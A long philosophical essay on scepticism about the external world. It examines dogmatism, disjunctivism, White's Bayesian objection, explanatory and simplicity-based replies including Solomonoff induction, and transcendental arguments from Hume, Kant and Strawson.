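James Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, defends *dogmatism*, the view that a person who seems to see a cup thereby has some justification for believing that there is a cup. They do not need to be justified in believing anything else first, such as that their eyesight is reliable or that they are not a brain in a vat.

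Pryor calls this kind of justification *immediate*. A driver who sees the fuel gauge at "E" and realises that the tank is empty does not have it, however quickly the thought comes, because the driver relies on background knowledge about gauges. Someone who sees a light ahead and believes that there is a light ahead relies on no such knowledge. Similarly, we may say that we see a policeman, but we rely on seeing a figure in a blue coat and knowing how policemen dress. Pryor limits immediate justification to what we perceive directly, rather than by perceiving something else.

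Immediate justification is also provisional. A person can lose it by getting evidence that the belief is false, that their senses are malfunctioning, or that something else explains the experience. Pryor imagines a ticker tape appearing at the bottom of someone's visual field with the words "You are a brain in a vat". That person would need an independent reason to dismiss the message before relying on their eyes again. But the bare possibility of being in a vat is not evidence of being in one, and Pryor thinks it does not weaken the person's justification.

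Pryor's main argument for dogmatism is that it is the natural view. If you ask someone what justifies them in believing there are hands in front of them, they will probably answer that they can see the hands. They will not offer a premise about their experience and another about how reliable such experiences are. Pryor thinks we should keep this view until an objection forces us to give it up. He also separates being justified in a belief from being able to defend it, and quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a small child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it.

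In 2001, Michael Huemer defended a more general view, *phenomenal conservatism*, according to which a person has at least some justification for believing what seems true to them, unless they have reason to doubt it. The view covers memories and intuitions as well as perceptions, and dogmatism is roughly the same view limited to perception.

If the dogmatists are right, Moore's proof is better than it looks. His experience justifies him in believing that he has hands, and from this he can infer that there is a material world. Pryor later said the proof seems odd because it cannot persuade people who already doubt its conclusion, since their doubt keeps them from trusting the experience. But Moore may not have been a dogmatist himself, since he agreed in his reply to Russell that he never knew *immediately* that something was a pencil.

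Dogmatism treats the person in the kitchen and the brain in the vat as equally justified, because Pryor believes that experiences would justify us however unreliable they were. He calls the prospects of converting a sceptic "somewhat dim", and aims only to show people who are not sceptics that they can reject one of the sceptic's premises without denying anything obvious about perception. It is not clear that a dogmatist can do this, because the view has a surprising consequence. Someone who had no justification for denying that they are a handless brain in a vat could get some just by looking at their hands, although the vat would have given them the same experience.

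### Disjunctivism

*Disjunctivists* hold that a person who sees a cup has something that the brain in the vat lacks. John McDowell is the best-known defender of the view, which goes back to J. M. Hinton. According to McDowell, an experience as of a cup is *either* a direct awareness of the cup *or* a state that merely seems like one. He takes these to be different kinds of state, even though the person may be unable to tell which one they are in. He rejects what he calls the "highest common factor" idea, which is that seeing a cup and hallucinating one involve the same experience with different causes, as many philosophers have supposed.

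On this account, someone who sees a cup has the cup itself in view, which would be impossible if there were no cup. They do not have to infer that it is there from an experience that a hallucination could also have produced. So the sceptic is wrong to say that the evidence of the senses is never conclusive. When the father at the zoo sees zebras, his seeing them rules out disguised mules as surely as it rules out lions.

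Wright objects that the sceptic can grant that seeing and hallucinating are different states. A cautious person can always make only the weaker claim "Either I am perceiving a hand or I am in some kind of delusional state". In ordinary life we accept the first half whenever we have no evidence for the second. Wright says this would be a fallacy unless we had some standing reason to discount delusions, and it is hard to think of one except the belief that delusions are rare. That belief amounts to assuming that there is a material world much as it appears to be. The sceptic can then ask, as before, what justifies that assumption.

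A disjunctivist might answer that Wright has changed the subject from having a reason to being able to tell that one has it. If I am seeing a hand, then I have a conclusive reason to believe it is there, whether or not I can prove that I am not hallucinating. This seems a fair defense of the person in the kitchen. But the disjunction was meant for a person who wonders which half is true, and McDowell's theory does not help them find out. Like externalism, disjunctivism explains how we could be justified if things are going well.

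### White's objection

Roger White argues in *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006) that an experience cannot justify a belief unless the person has independent justification for rejecting the sceptical alternatives. His best-known argument uses probability theory and applies to any hypothesis that predicts the experience and conflicts with the belief.

Let E be the fact that I seem to see my hands, and let S be the hypothesis that I am a handless brain in a vat having that experience. Suppose, before I look, I give "I have hands" a probability of 0.5 and S a probability of 0.01. The remaining 0.49 goes to hypotheses on which I would not have the experience, for instance that I lost my hands in an accident and would see that they are gone. The probability of E is 0.9 if I have hands, since the room might be dark, and 1 if S is true.

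I use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each hypothesis should be after I look. I multiply each prior probability by the chance of E on that hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of the products, 0.46.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of E | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have hands | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.978 |
| S: I am a handless brain in a vat | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.022 |
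| Neither | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experience raises the probability that I have hands from 0.5 to about 0.978, entirely by eliminating the hypotheses on which I would have had a different experience. It also raises the probability of S from 0.01 to about 0.022. But the odds that I have hands, relative to S, fall from 50:1 to 45:1.

This does not depend on the numbers I chose. If S guarantees E, then Bayes' theorem gives

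P(S | E) = P(S) / P(E).

P(E) cannot be greater than 1, so E can never make S less probable. If P(E) is less than 1 and P(S) is greater than 0, E makes S more probable. This means my confidence that S is false cannot come from the experience. In the example, that confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.978, and it stayed high only because it was high before the experience.

The prior for S also limits how confident I can become that I have hands. Having hands implies that S is false, so after I look, "I have hands" can be no more probable than "S is false", which can be no more probable than it was before I looked. Suppose I had given S a prior of 0.45 instead of 0.01, leaving 0.05 for the other hypotheses. Prior times likelihood would then be 0.45 for both S and "I have hands", and the probability that I have hands would still be 0.5 after I looked. Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, presents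 this result as a challenge to dogmatists, who say that the experience can justify me in believing that I have hands even if I had no justification for rejecting S.

White also offers a more concrete case, which the course notes *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) lay out step by step. While Jack sleeps, an experimenter draws one of three cards at random. One card requires the experimenter to replace Jack's hands with fakes, one to leave them alone, and one to remove them and leave stumps. When Jack wakes with his arms under the sheets, the probability that he does not have fake hands is 2/3. He lifts his arms and sees what look like hands. This rules out the third card, so the probability drops to 1/2. A dogmatist can say that Jack has unusual grounds for suspicion, which undermine his experience, but the arithmetic works the same way when fakes are extremely rare. If a woman takes what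 look like hands out of her pockets, the chance that she has fake hands rises slightly, because we have ruled out that she has no hands.

Another of White's arguments, which does not use Bayes' theorem, involves a *super-fake hand*, which looks like a hand and magically prevents anyone from getting evidence that it is a fake. Suppose Moore is about to raise his arm. If no hand appears, he has no super-fake hand. If one appears and we find some reason to suspect it, it is not a super-fake, since a super-fake leaves no such evidence. If one appears and we find nothing suspicious, then according to dogmatists we are justified in believing that it is a hand, and hence that it is not a super-fake. So dogmatists know in advance that, whatever happens, they will be justified in believing that Moore has no super-fake hand. White thinks that anyone who is justified in believing this is already justified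 in believing that he has none. If so, we have that justification before the experience, although dogmatists said we didn't need it.

### Can dogmatists answer?

Some replies dispute White's account of what a person learns from an experience. White updates on the fact that I am *having an experience* as of hands. Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, objects that White treats having an experience as the same as believing that one has it. Miller similarly objects that if dogmatists are right, the experience directly justifies the belief that I have hands, so I should update on "I have hands" as well as on E, or instead of it. He uses a rule from Richard Jeffrey, which allows an experience to raise the probability of a claim without making it certain, and then adjusts the other probabilities to fit. In the example above, if the experience directly raises the probability of "I have hands" from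 0.5 to 0.9 and I update on nothing else, the probability of S falls from 0.01 to 0.002.

Miller shows that dogmatism does not contradict the laws of probability. But White's argument about the future seems to apply to Miller's proposal. Suppose I am about to look and do not know what I will see. My confidence that S is false will go up if I have the hand experience, according to Miller's rule, and it will also go up if I don't, because S guarantees the experience. I can work this out before I open my eyes, so it is hard to see why I should wait to become more confident.

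Pryor's own 2013 reply also concerns the rules of updating. Dogmatists need to allow for undermining evidence, such as learning that a red light is shining on a wall that looks red. Before I look at the wall, learning about the light may not change how likely I think it is that the wall is red. If my experience then raises my confidence that the wall is red, Jeffrey's rule preserves this independence, so learning about the light afterwards still makes no difference, although it obviously should. Pryor concluded that the standard rules do not fit undermining evidence well, which gives dogmatists some reason to distrust a refutation that relies on them. Not everyone agrees that the rules conflict with undermining evidence. Even if they do, they need repair only in cases of misleading lighting and the like, and the repaired rules might still let E count against S.

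Brian Weatherson explored a different change to the standard theory in 2007. Someone who has no idea whether S is true need not give it a definite probability such as 0.5. *Imprecise* Bayesians represent that person's state of mind with a set of probability assignments, some of which may give S a low probability and others a high one. Weatherson proposed that experience updates each assignment in the usual way and can also remove some of them. If the hand experience removes those that made S probable, the person can go from having no view about S to being confident that it is false.

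This is the change dogmatists want, but they need a reason to remove those assignments rather than the others. In the example, the assignment that gave S a prior of 0.01 gave the hand experience a probability of 0.46, while the one that gave S a prior of 0.45 gave the experience a probability of 0.9. The second assignment predicted the experience better, so if the experience is evidence against either of them, it should be the first.

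A more surprising reply is to question the logic. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, consider the claim "if it appears that there is a cup, then there is a cup". In classical logic, this claim is true whenever no cup appears to be there. Learning that a cup does appear to be there rules out those cases, so it can never make the claim more probable. The proof assumes that either it appears that there is a cup or it does not. Intuitionistic logic, which some philosophers of mathematics prefer, does not accept every statement of this form. Jehle and Weatherson construct an intuitionistic model in which the appearance raises the claim from any probability above zero to certainty. They add that such an increase is possible even for someone only slightly unsure which logic is right.

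The mathematics is correct, but it is hard to believe that our justification for trusting our eyes depends on doubts about classical logic. Martin Smith also argues, in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*, that a version of the objection survives the change of logic. It seems more promising to question an assumption that Jehle and Weatherson mention in a footnote, that the person's evidence is only that there *appears* to be a cup. A disjunctivist would say that someone who sees the cup has the cup itself as evidence. If S is true, that evidence has zero probability, so having it reduces the probability of S to zero. Wright's cautious person will still want to know whether they have that evidence or only seem to.

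The reply that concedes most to White may be the best. Nicholas Silins suggested in 2007 that my experience might justify me in believing that I have hands only if I have justification for rejecting S, even though that justification isn't what makes my belief about my hands justified. Similarly, everyone who is justified in believing that it is raining is also justified in believing that it is either raining or not, but this is not why their belief that it is raining is justified. If Silins is right, the calculation is sound, but the experience can still justify the belief immediately. Miller finds this unsatisfying because we would still need prior justification for giving sceptical hypotheses a low probability.

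Stewart Cohen has suggested how a dogmatist could get the prior justification that White demands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, suppose it is rational to move from an experience as of something red to the belief that something red is there. We can then apply the same rule to an experience that we only suppose we are having. We conclude that something red is there, then drop the supposition, which leaves us with "if I have an experience as of something red, then something red is there". We have reached this without looking at anything, so it can serve as the prior justification. The difficulty is that a believer in tea leaves could do the same. If the rule "believe what the leaves foretell" were rational, its user could conclude, without looking at any leaves, that whatever they foretell is true. Cohen's method therefore helps only those who are already right about which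 rules are rational.

I think White's main point is still right despite these replies. Experience can give us excellent reasons to believe that the cup is on the table and not in the sink, because it rules out hypotheses that predict something else. It cannot rule out a hypothesis designed to predict everything we experience, such as the hypothesis that we are brains in vats. Dogmatists can still be right that experience supports ordinary people's beliefs directly, and that people need not think about vats before they trust their eyes. But they cannot also say that experience makes the vat hypothesis improbable unless they give up standard assumptions about evidence or updating, and they have not found convincing replacements for those assumptions.

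The sceptic therefore needs to claim that, before any evidence, the vat is no less worthy of belief than an ordinary world. Rinard, in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, makes this an explicit premise of the sceptical argument and then argues that it would also undermine our trust in memory. Suppose the vat's builders ran it for only one minute and gave the brain false memories of a whole life. If we have no reason to prefer an ordinary world to a vat, we have no reason to prefer an ordinary past to this invented one, so we cannot trust our memories. But the argument for scepticism is too long to hold in mind all at once, so when we reach its end we rely on remembering that we went through the earlier steps. Someone who accepts the argument therefore ends up believing a conclusion that, by their own standards, they should not believe.

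Rinard does not claim that every sceptic must accept her reasoning, and a sceptic who thinks the argument is short enough to grasp at once may escape it. If it works, it shows that at least one of the sceptic's premises is wrong, but not which one, like Moore's argument about his pencil. We would still not know what makes an ordinary world more probable, before we look, than one in which we are brains in vats.

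## Is a real world the best explanation of experience?

Many philosophers think that an ordinary world is more probable than a vat because it explains our experiences better. Scientists similarly believed in atoms long before anyone could observe one, because atoms explained how gases behave and how chemicals combine. In an *inference to the best explanation*, we accept a hypothesis because it would explain our evidence better than its rivals would. If such inferences are legitimate, Hume's complaint that nobody can observe a cup alongside the experience it causes may not matter.

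### The cat and the matchbox

Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, traces this reply to John Locke in the seventeenth century. Bertrand Russell gave the best-known short version in *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Russell started from *sense-data*, the colours, shapes and feelings of hardness that we are directly aware of. He could not appeal to other people who see the same objects, because he knew of those people only through his senses. He therefore looked within one person's experience for evidence that something exists outside it.

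Bertrand Russell imagined seeing a cat in one part of a room and, a little later, in another. If the cat exists when he is not looking, it walked across. If it is only a set of sense-data, such as patches of colour, it ceased to exist and then reappeared somewhere else. The cat also seems to get hungry between meals, but sense-data cannot be hungry, and it would be odd for its hunger to grow while it did not exist. Russell concluded that a real cat is the simpler hypothesis, though he admitted that the argument was "less strong than we could wish".

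Russell's argument about the cat works well against the idea that my experiences are a dream with nothing behind it. It works less well against a deceiving demon, who could keep track of where the cat would have walked and how long ago it would have eaten, and arrange my experiences to match. Russell's successors therefore had to show that a real cat explains those experiences better than the demon does.

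One way to do this is to examine what a solid object explains. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, describes an artist who traces on a pane of glass whatever she sees through it with one eye. She can learn little from a single image about what produced it. Three lines that meet at a point may come from the corner of a box, or from three separate sticks that happen to line up. But if she moves slightly to one side, the lines from the box stay joined, while those from the sticks no longer meet. After enough movements, she can find a shape that fits all the images and rule out most of the others.

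A reasoner can work out from geometry alone which images a given shape will produce. A coin produces an ellipse from most positions, and a circle or a straight line from only a few. Laurence BonJour gives the example of a matchbox, whose sides change shape together, more or less smoothly, as we look at it from different angles. From a moving train, the bushes beside the track seem to rush past while a distant barn hardly moves. If we suppose that the viewer moves among stable objects in space, we can explain all of this with the same few principles.

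### Why two cups cannot be in one place

A sceptic can answer that a computer producing our experiences would explain them equally well. Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, considered a computer that has a file for every object in the ordinary world. When a draught would have moved a sheet of paper, the file for the draught activates the file for the paper, which makes the computer's victim see the paper move. Each cause in the real world has a counterpart in the computer, so the two explanations seem to have the same structure.

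Vogel argued that real objects explain our experiences better than a computer simulation does. Suppose I put a red cup on a shelf and then try to put a blue cup in exactly the same place. The blue cup bumps into the red one. According to Vogel, this has to happen if the cups are real, because two different things cannot be in the same place at the same time. In a simulation, the computer's file for the red cup contains something that stands in for its location, say the number 12, and the file for the blue cup could contain 12 as well. To give me the right experiences, the computer needs an additional rule that no two such files may have the same location number. The rule could have been different, so it is one more unexplained fact. Other things being equal, Vogel prefers the hypothesis with fewer unexplained facts.

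The example may be weaker than it looks. If cups consist of tiny particles, they may keep each other out only because of the forces between those particles, which could have been different. In that case the real world also needs a contingent rule. Vogel's example of distance is better. If the table is three metres from the sink, and the sink is four metres from the door, the table cannot be more than seven metres from the door. A computer that stored the three distances separately could store 3, 4 and 9, unless it had a rule against doing so. A programmer could avoid this by storing positions and calculating the distances from them, but would then have to choose the formula, which is also a rule.

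Hasan thinks that Vogel's argument fails against a demon who imagines a space instead of storing numbers. If no triangle can have one side longer than the other two together, the demon cannot imagine such a triangle, so its imaginary kitchen obeys the same necessities as a real one. The philosopher Kevin McCain replied on Vogel's behalf that the demon must also choose to imagine a space and must not change its mind. But a real world must also have a particular arrangement and remain stable, and Hasan doubts that the demon's choice adds anything beyond that.

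In *Skepticism and elegance*, Matthew Gifford (2013) raises a different objection, arguing that Vogel ignores the gap between having a property and appearing to have it. A cup does not look round simply by being round, so a full explanation must include whatever connects its shape to its appearance. Gifford takes this to defeat the whole strategy. It does show that real objects alone do not explain appearances, but a deceiver also has to produce those appearances, and Gifford would need a further argument to show that the deceiver can do so more simply.

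### Does a copy need more machinery than the original?

BonJour distinguished two kinds of explanation of experience. In an *analog* explanation, the objects that cause my experiences have roughly the features I experience, as when a real matchbox causes my experience of a matchbox. In a *digital* explanation, something such as a computer represents a world like that and uses the representation to produce my experiences. The digital explanation seems to depend on the analog one, because it succeeds only if a real matchbox would have given me these experiences and the computer imitates the matchbox correctly. The analog explanation requires only the first condition.

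BonJour put this forward tentatively, because an all-powerful deceiver could not fail to imitate a matchbox, so the second condition might add no risk. The laws of probability also do not settle the matter by themselves, because on the vat hypothesis the computer exists instead of the kitchen. If the hypothesis were that a computer copies a real kitchen, it would add a claim to the kitchen hypothesis and so could not be more probable than it.

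Some sceptics hold that a deceiver is the simpler hypothesis, since it requires only two minds and no planets, trees or cups. Hasan replies that the deceiver needs an idea for every object and moving part that the real-world hypothesis uses to explain my experiences. It also needs a lasting intention to deceive me, which has no counterpart in the real world. The sceptic could drop the intention and suppose that the deceiver's ideas cause my experiences automatically. But the deceiver also has ideas of atoms and distant regions of space, so Hasan asks why I experience only what is near one particular pair of eyes. If the world is real, this is because only things that affect my sense organs can affect what I experience.

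The vat hypothesis can avoid this objection if the computer simulates eyes too. Suppose it simulates the whole kitchen, including a person at the table, and sends my brain the signals that the simulated eyes produce. This would explain why I see the cup and not the atoms. The vat hypothesis still adds the computer and its connection to my brain, but this addition could be small compared with everything the two hypotheses share. A copy this thorough may not even deceive me. Chalmers argues in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* that people in scenarios with the right structure would have mostly true beliefs.

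### Do we infer that there are cups?

Someone who looks at a cup doesn't normally reason about explanations. Russell agreed that we do not first come to believe in an external world by argument. Reynolds goes further in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, arguing that perceptual beliefs are justified, but not as inferences to the best explanation, and that sceptical arguments persuade us by making us treat them as such inferences.

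Littlejohn (2014), in *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism*, argues against the explanatory reply. Its supporters point to patterns in experience: what we see is orderly, our senses agree with each other, and things are usually where we expect them to be. But a single glance at your hands seems to justify believing that you have hands, even if the rest of your experience lacks these patterns. Someone who accepts closure and says that the patterns are needed to reject the hypothesis that we are brains in vats has to deny this. Littlejohn also asks how we have access to the patterns, since we must remember them and the vat's operators could have given us false memories.

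The explanatory reply can still work despite these points if it is about prior probability. The vat and kitchen hypotheses predict the same patterns, so Bradley looks for the kitchen's advantage in the hypothesis itself, for instance in its simplicity. That advantage would give me the prior reason White asked for. As Silins suggested, I could need that reason without basing my belief in the cup on it.

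Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, objects that treating sceptical hypotheses as improbable just because they are sceptical explains nothing and gives bad advice. He imagines Frank, who has lived a normal life until he seems to wake up as a strange creature in a laboratory. Frank gets used to the laboratory, and then seems to wake up again, and again. Perhaps he should suspend judgment about whether any of his experiences have been accurate, but a rule that always required him to reject total deception would not allow this. If his confidence instead depends on how well an ordinary world explains his experiences, it can fall as the explanation gets worse.

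### Why should simplicity point to truth?

Simple theories are easier to remember and use, but that doesn't make them more likely to be true. Bas van Fraassen made this objection in 1980 (recounted in Beebe 2017, *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*). Van Fraassen held that simplicity and explanatory power reflect human interests, and that a theory does not become more probable by answering the questions that happen to matter to us.

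The good record of simple theories does not show that the simpler explanation of our experiences is true. Like a person's record of accurate perceptions, it counts as evidence only if we already trust our senses. Even if we count only successful predictions about our own experiences, the record can't include a case where two hypotheses predicted the same experiences and the simpler one turned out to be true.

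Justifying a preference for simple theories by their past success is also circular. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hume argued that we cannot use past experience to show that the future will resemble the past, since the argument would assume what it is meant to prove. Similarly, suppose that simple theories have always done well so far. This fits the hypothesis that they always do well and the hypothesis that they do well until tomorrow and badly afterwards. We prefer the first because it is simpler, which assumes the preference we were trying to justify.

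So if simplicity is a reason to believe something, it seems we must know this without relying on experience. James Beebe reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper, *The abductivist reply to skepticism*. He argued that most versions of the explanatory reply fail, but that those that appeal to *a priori* reasons, which do not depend on experience, can avoid the usual objections.

Michael Huemer has offered an argument for favouring simpler theories, which Bradley examines. For any set of facts, there is a simplest theory (or a tie) but no most complicated one, since we can always add something. The probabilities of all the theories cannot add up to more than 1, so if there are infinitely many theories, their probabilities must eventually shrink towards zero as the theories get more complicated. A moderately complicated theory could still be the most probable, but it would be arbitrary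 to put the peak at one level of complexity rather than another. The least arbitrary arrangement therefore gives the simplest theory the highest probability and assigns lower probabilities as complexity increases.

Bradley applies this to layers of deception. I might be in the real world, in a simulation, in a simulation inside a simulation, and so on forever. The argument makes the real world the most probable of these, but possibly only slightly. Suppose each layer is nine tenths as probable as the one before. The real world then has a probability of 0.1, the first simulation 0.09, the second 0.081, and all the simulations together 0.9. I am probably deceived, even though the real world is more probable than any single simulation. I am justified in believing in the kitchen only if it is more probable than all of its rivals combined.

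Beebe also argues against sceptics who say that explanatory merit doesn't count. If I believe that an animal at the zoo is a zebra, the hypothesis that it is a lion conflicts with my belief but doesn't threaten it. The hypothesis that it is a disguised mule does threaten it, because it would explain the stripes. Beebe concludes that sceptics rely on explanations too. They do, but a sceptic can accept that a rival hypothesis has to account for my evidence and still deny that the simplest account is the most probable, which is the claim van Fraassen doubted.

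### Measuring simplicity in bits

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact rule for how fast probability should fall as hypotheses become more complicated. In *Solomonoff induction*, a hypothesis is a computer program that produces a sequence of data, such as everything a person will ever experience, written as zeros and ones. The hypothesis gets a weight of about 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

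The formula comes from imagining a computer that runs a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular program of three bits is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, and the chance of getting a particular program of K bits is 2^-K. The physicist Markus Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, illustrates what this favours. A string of a million zeros is long but easy to describe, so a short program can print it. A string of 1,000 random coin tosses is much shorter, but there is usually no better way to describe it than to write it out. The total probability of seeing data that begin with x is

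M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p),

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p. As data arrive, we discard the programs that predicted something else. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

Under this version of simplicity, a hypothesis with more objects can be simpler, because a program that generates an enormous universe from a few laws can be shorter than one that generates only the irregular part of it that I see. So a deceiver hypothesis does not get a higher weight merely because it leaves out the distant galaxies.

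Suppose the shortest program for a vat is the program for an ordinary kitchen plus some extra bits for the deceiving machinery. If these are the only two hypotheses, the results are as follows.

| Extra bits for the vat | Odds of kitchen to vat | Probability of the vat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | about 0.1% |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 to 1 | about 8 × 10^-31 |

Ten bits can record ten yes-or-no choices, and a hundred can store about twelve letters of ordinary text. A deceiver that takes even a hundred bits to describe is hardly worth considering. Bradley's layers also stop being a problem, because if each layer adds ten bits, all the layers together have 1/1,023 of the weight of the real world. But the probabilities of different kinds of deceiver add up, so 1,024 kinds that take ten bits each would together be as probable as the real world.

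These figures depend on the programming language. If a language had a single short command meaning "put a deceiver here", the deceiver would add very little to the length of the vat program. A translator of some fixed length can convert programs between any two general-purpose languages, so changing the language changes a weight by at most a constant factor. But that factor may be huge. If the translator is 200 bits long, changing the language could in principle erase a 100-bit advantage.

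When two hypotheses predict different data, enough data will usually outweigh the factor. The vat and kitchen hypotheses never predict different data, so the factor never goes away. Müller writes that, as a matter of principle, there is no correct choice of machine. Someone who chooses a language in which cups are easier to describe than deceivers has to explain why that language is better, and van Fraassen's objection about human interests applies again.

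Solomonoff's method has a guarantee about prediction. If a computable process generates the data, M gives any sequence at least 2^-K times the probability that the process itself gives it, where K is the length of the shortest program for the process. Over a whole lifetime of data, a person who predicts with M can therefore do only a limited amount worse than someone who knew the process from the start. Any method that gave the true process some weight would have a guarantee of the same form, with that weight in place of 2^-K, so the guarantee doesn't prove that the shortest program is the most likely to be true.

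It also doesn't show what exists. A program that simulates a kitchen and prints what the eyes in it receive could describe a real kitchen, a simulation of one, or a world that contains only my experiences, which follow the same pattern. If I am in a vat, any detail of the vat that never affects my experience makes the program longer without improving its predictions, so the shortest program omits that detail even though it is real. The extra bits in the table count against the vat only if we assume that the world contains just what the shortest program describes, and that assumption is the preference for simplicity that needed justifying.

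### A world derived from an observer

Müller's theory starts with the observer and doesn't assume an external world. He thinks puzzles about quantum measurement, copied people and simulated minds all come down to the question "What will I see next?" He tries to answer it without first saying what the world is like.

Müller represents everything that an observer currently perceives and remembers, consciously or not, as a finite string of zeros and ones that grows one bit at a time. His main postulate is that the chance of the next bit is its algorithmic probability given the string so far, which is a version of Solomonoff's M adjusted so that the probabilities add up to 1. He means this as an objective chance, not somebody's degree of belief. For example, an insect about to crawl off a table has a large chance of experiencing a fall, even though it isn't intelligent enough to expect one.

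Regularities tend to persist under this rule. If an observer's last 1,000 bits have all been zeros, a program that prints zeros forever is short. A program that switches to ones after a particular number of zeros has to contain that number, which takes about ten bits for a typical number of that size, so the pattern is very roughly a thousand times more likely to continue than to break at that point. Müller proves more generally that, over the long run, it will appear to observers as if they live in an external world that evolves according to simple, computable, probabilistic laws. He also derives a kind of objective reality on which different observers agree, though he finds that it breaks down in some extreme situations.

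The theory makes strong assumptions: that there is an objective chance of what an observer will see next, that this chance depends only on the observer's own state, and that algorithmic probability is the right way to calculate it. Müller avoids choosing a programming language by counting only results that hold for every choice as predictions. Newton's physics gives definite outcomes and quantum theory gives definite probabilities, but Müller's theory gives an infinite family of probability distributions. He also admits that the postulates he uses are deficient, because the string only gets longer and so observers never forget anything. He treats them as an approximation for cases in which forgetting can be ignored.

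If Müller is right, an observer would have orderly experiences, as if of cats crossing rooms and cups keeping their shape, even though nothing in the theory's foundations exists independently of observers. His result therefore does not show that there are cups. Russell took that kind of order as a reason to believe in matter, because he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence without matter. Müller gets the order by building a preference for simplicity into the chances. A believer in matter can ask why the chances should favour simplicity if no world produces them, but Müller can ask why the material world has simple laws.

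## May a reasoner simply assume that there is an external world?

Preferring simple explanations is itself an assumption, and experience cannot support it. Many people conclude that we should stop looking for an argument and simply assume that there is an external world. This may be the most common response to scepticism, but the philosophers who have defended it make different claims. Some say that we cannot help believing in the world. Others say that we could not have experiences like ours without a world, or that nobody could inquire into anything without assuming one. Still others say that we have a right to the assumption, or that we lose nothing by making it.

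### Believing because we cannot help it

Hume's version is a claim about psychology. He called the existence of objects something "we must take for granted in all our reasonings" and tried to explain where the belief comes from. Suppose I look at a table, close my eyes and open them again. The table looks just as it did before, so my mind passes from the first perception to the second as easily as if I had been watching a single unchanging thing. My imagination fills the gap between them by supposing that the table went on existing while my eyes were closed. Hume compares the imagination to a galley that keeps gliding after the rowers have stopped.

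Hume did not think this justified the belief. At the end of the same chapter he admits that only "carelessness and in-attention" protect us from doubt, and predicts that a reader convinced by his arguments will believe in the external world again within an hour.

P. F. Strawson, a British philosopher, defended a similar view in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, Strawson held that we should recognise sceptical doubts as idle, because they cannot dislodge beliefs that nature has given us, and should not try to answer them with arguments. It seems unfair to call someone unreasonable for keeping a belief that nobody can give up.

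But a belief can be irresistible and false. A man with a persecutory delusion may be unable to stop believing that his neighbours are spying on him. We don't blame him for this, but his inability to stop is no evidence that they are spying. Similarly, Hume's observation that we cannot help believing in an external world explains why scepticism rarely changes how people behave, but it gives no reason to think that the belief is true.

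### Kant's Refutation of Idealism

Kant called it a scandal that philosophers had to assume the existence of things outside us "merely on faith". His Refutation of Idealism starts from something that Descartes did not doubt, which is that he has experiences, and tries to show that he could not be aware of them as he is unless there were things outside him. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. I am aware that my experiences have an order in time. For example, I know that I felt pleasure before I felt pain.
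2. I can be aware of this order only if I am aware of something that lasts from the earlier experience to the later one.
3. The lasting thing cannot be one of my experiences, because they come and go. It cannot be my self, because when I look inward I find only experiences and no lasting self.
4. So the lasting thing must be an object outside me in space.
5. So I am aware of objects outside me. I do not infer them from my experiences, because I could not put my experiences in order without them.

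Descartes thought that we know our own minds directly and have to infer everything else, but Kant thought that we can know the history of our own minds only because we perceive other things. He gives the example of telling the time by the sun's motion relative to objects on the earth. He allows that the thought "I am" does not depend on outer objects, so his argument doesn't answer a sceptic who claims to know only that they exist, and not what they experienced or when.

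McDonough's *Defending the Refutation of Idealism* clarifies the second step with a version by the Kant scholar Paul Guyer. Our memories are not marked with the times of the events. I can remember my fiftieth birthday and then my fifth, so the order in which memories come to me need not be the order in which things happened. To work out the real order, I need rules about what leads to what. If I remember a lit fuse and an explosion, I can put the fuse first because lighting fuses causes explosions. If I remember a headache and a departmental meeting, I can't tell from the memories alone which came first. I have to rely on some rule, and the rules we know are about things like fuses and clocks.

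McDonough finds one premise weakest, that these rules could not be laws of psychology. If they were, I could order my experiences without any knowledge of the external world. Guyer tried to show that such laws are impossible, but McDonough thinks it is enough that we are not aware of any. Sceptics insist that only evidence available to the reasoner counts, so they cannot appeal to psychological laws that nobody knows.

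Even if this works, a sceptic can accept the argument and conclude that we do not know the order of our own experiences either. McDonough grants this. On this reading, the Refutation shows only that it is unstable to be sure of one's mental history while doubting everything outside it.

### Stroud's objection

Kant's argument is the best-known example of a *transcendental argument*. Such an argument starts from something the sceptic accepts, such as that we have experiences of a certain kind, and claims that this would be impossible unless something the sceptic doubts were true. In 1968 Stroud objected that the sceptic can always reply that it is enough for us to *believe* the doubted thing, or for it to look true. Schüz, in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, describes the objection as a recipe in which "the belief that *p*" replaces *p* wherever the argument says that *p* is necessary.

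Suppose we apply the recipe to Kant. Perhaps I can know that my pleasure came before my pain only if I believe there is a clock on the wall that kept running between the two. But a brain in a vat could believe this too. If its computer always shows it a regular clock, the brain can put its experiences in order as well as I can. Kant would then have shown that we must think of ourselves as living among lasting objects. Hume thought so too, though for a different reason.

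Kant replied to something like this by saying that dreams and delusions are possible only because they reproduce earlier perceptions of external things. This may be true of human dreamers, but to use it against the vat hypothesis he would need to show that a computer could not supply a brain with the same material from the start.

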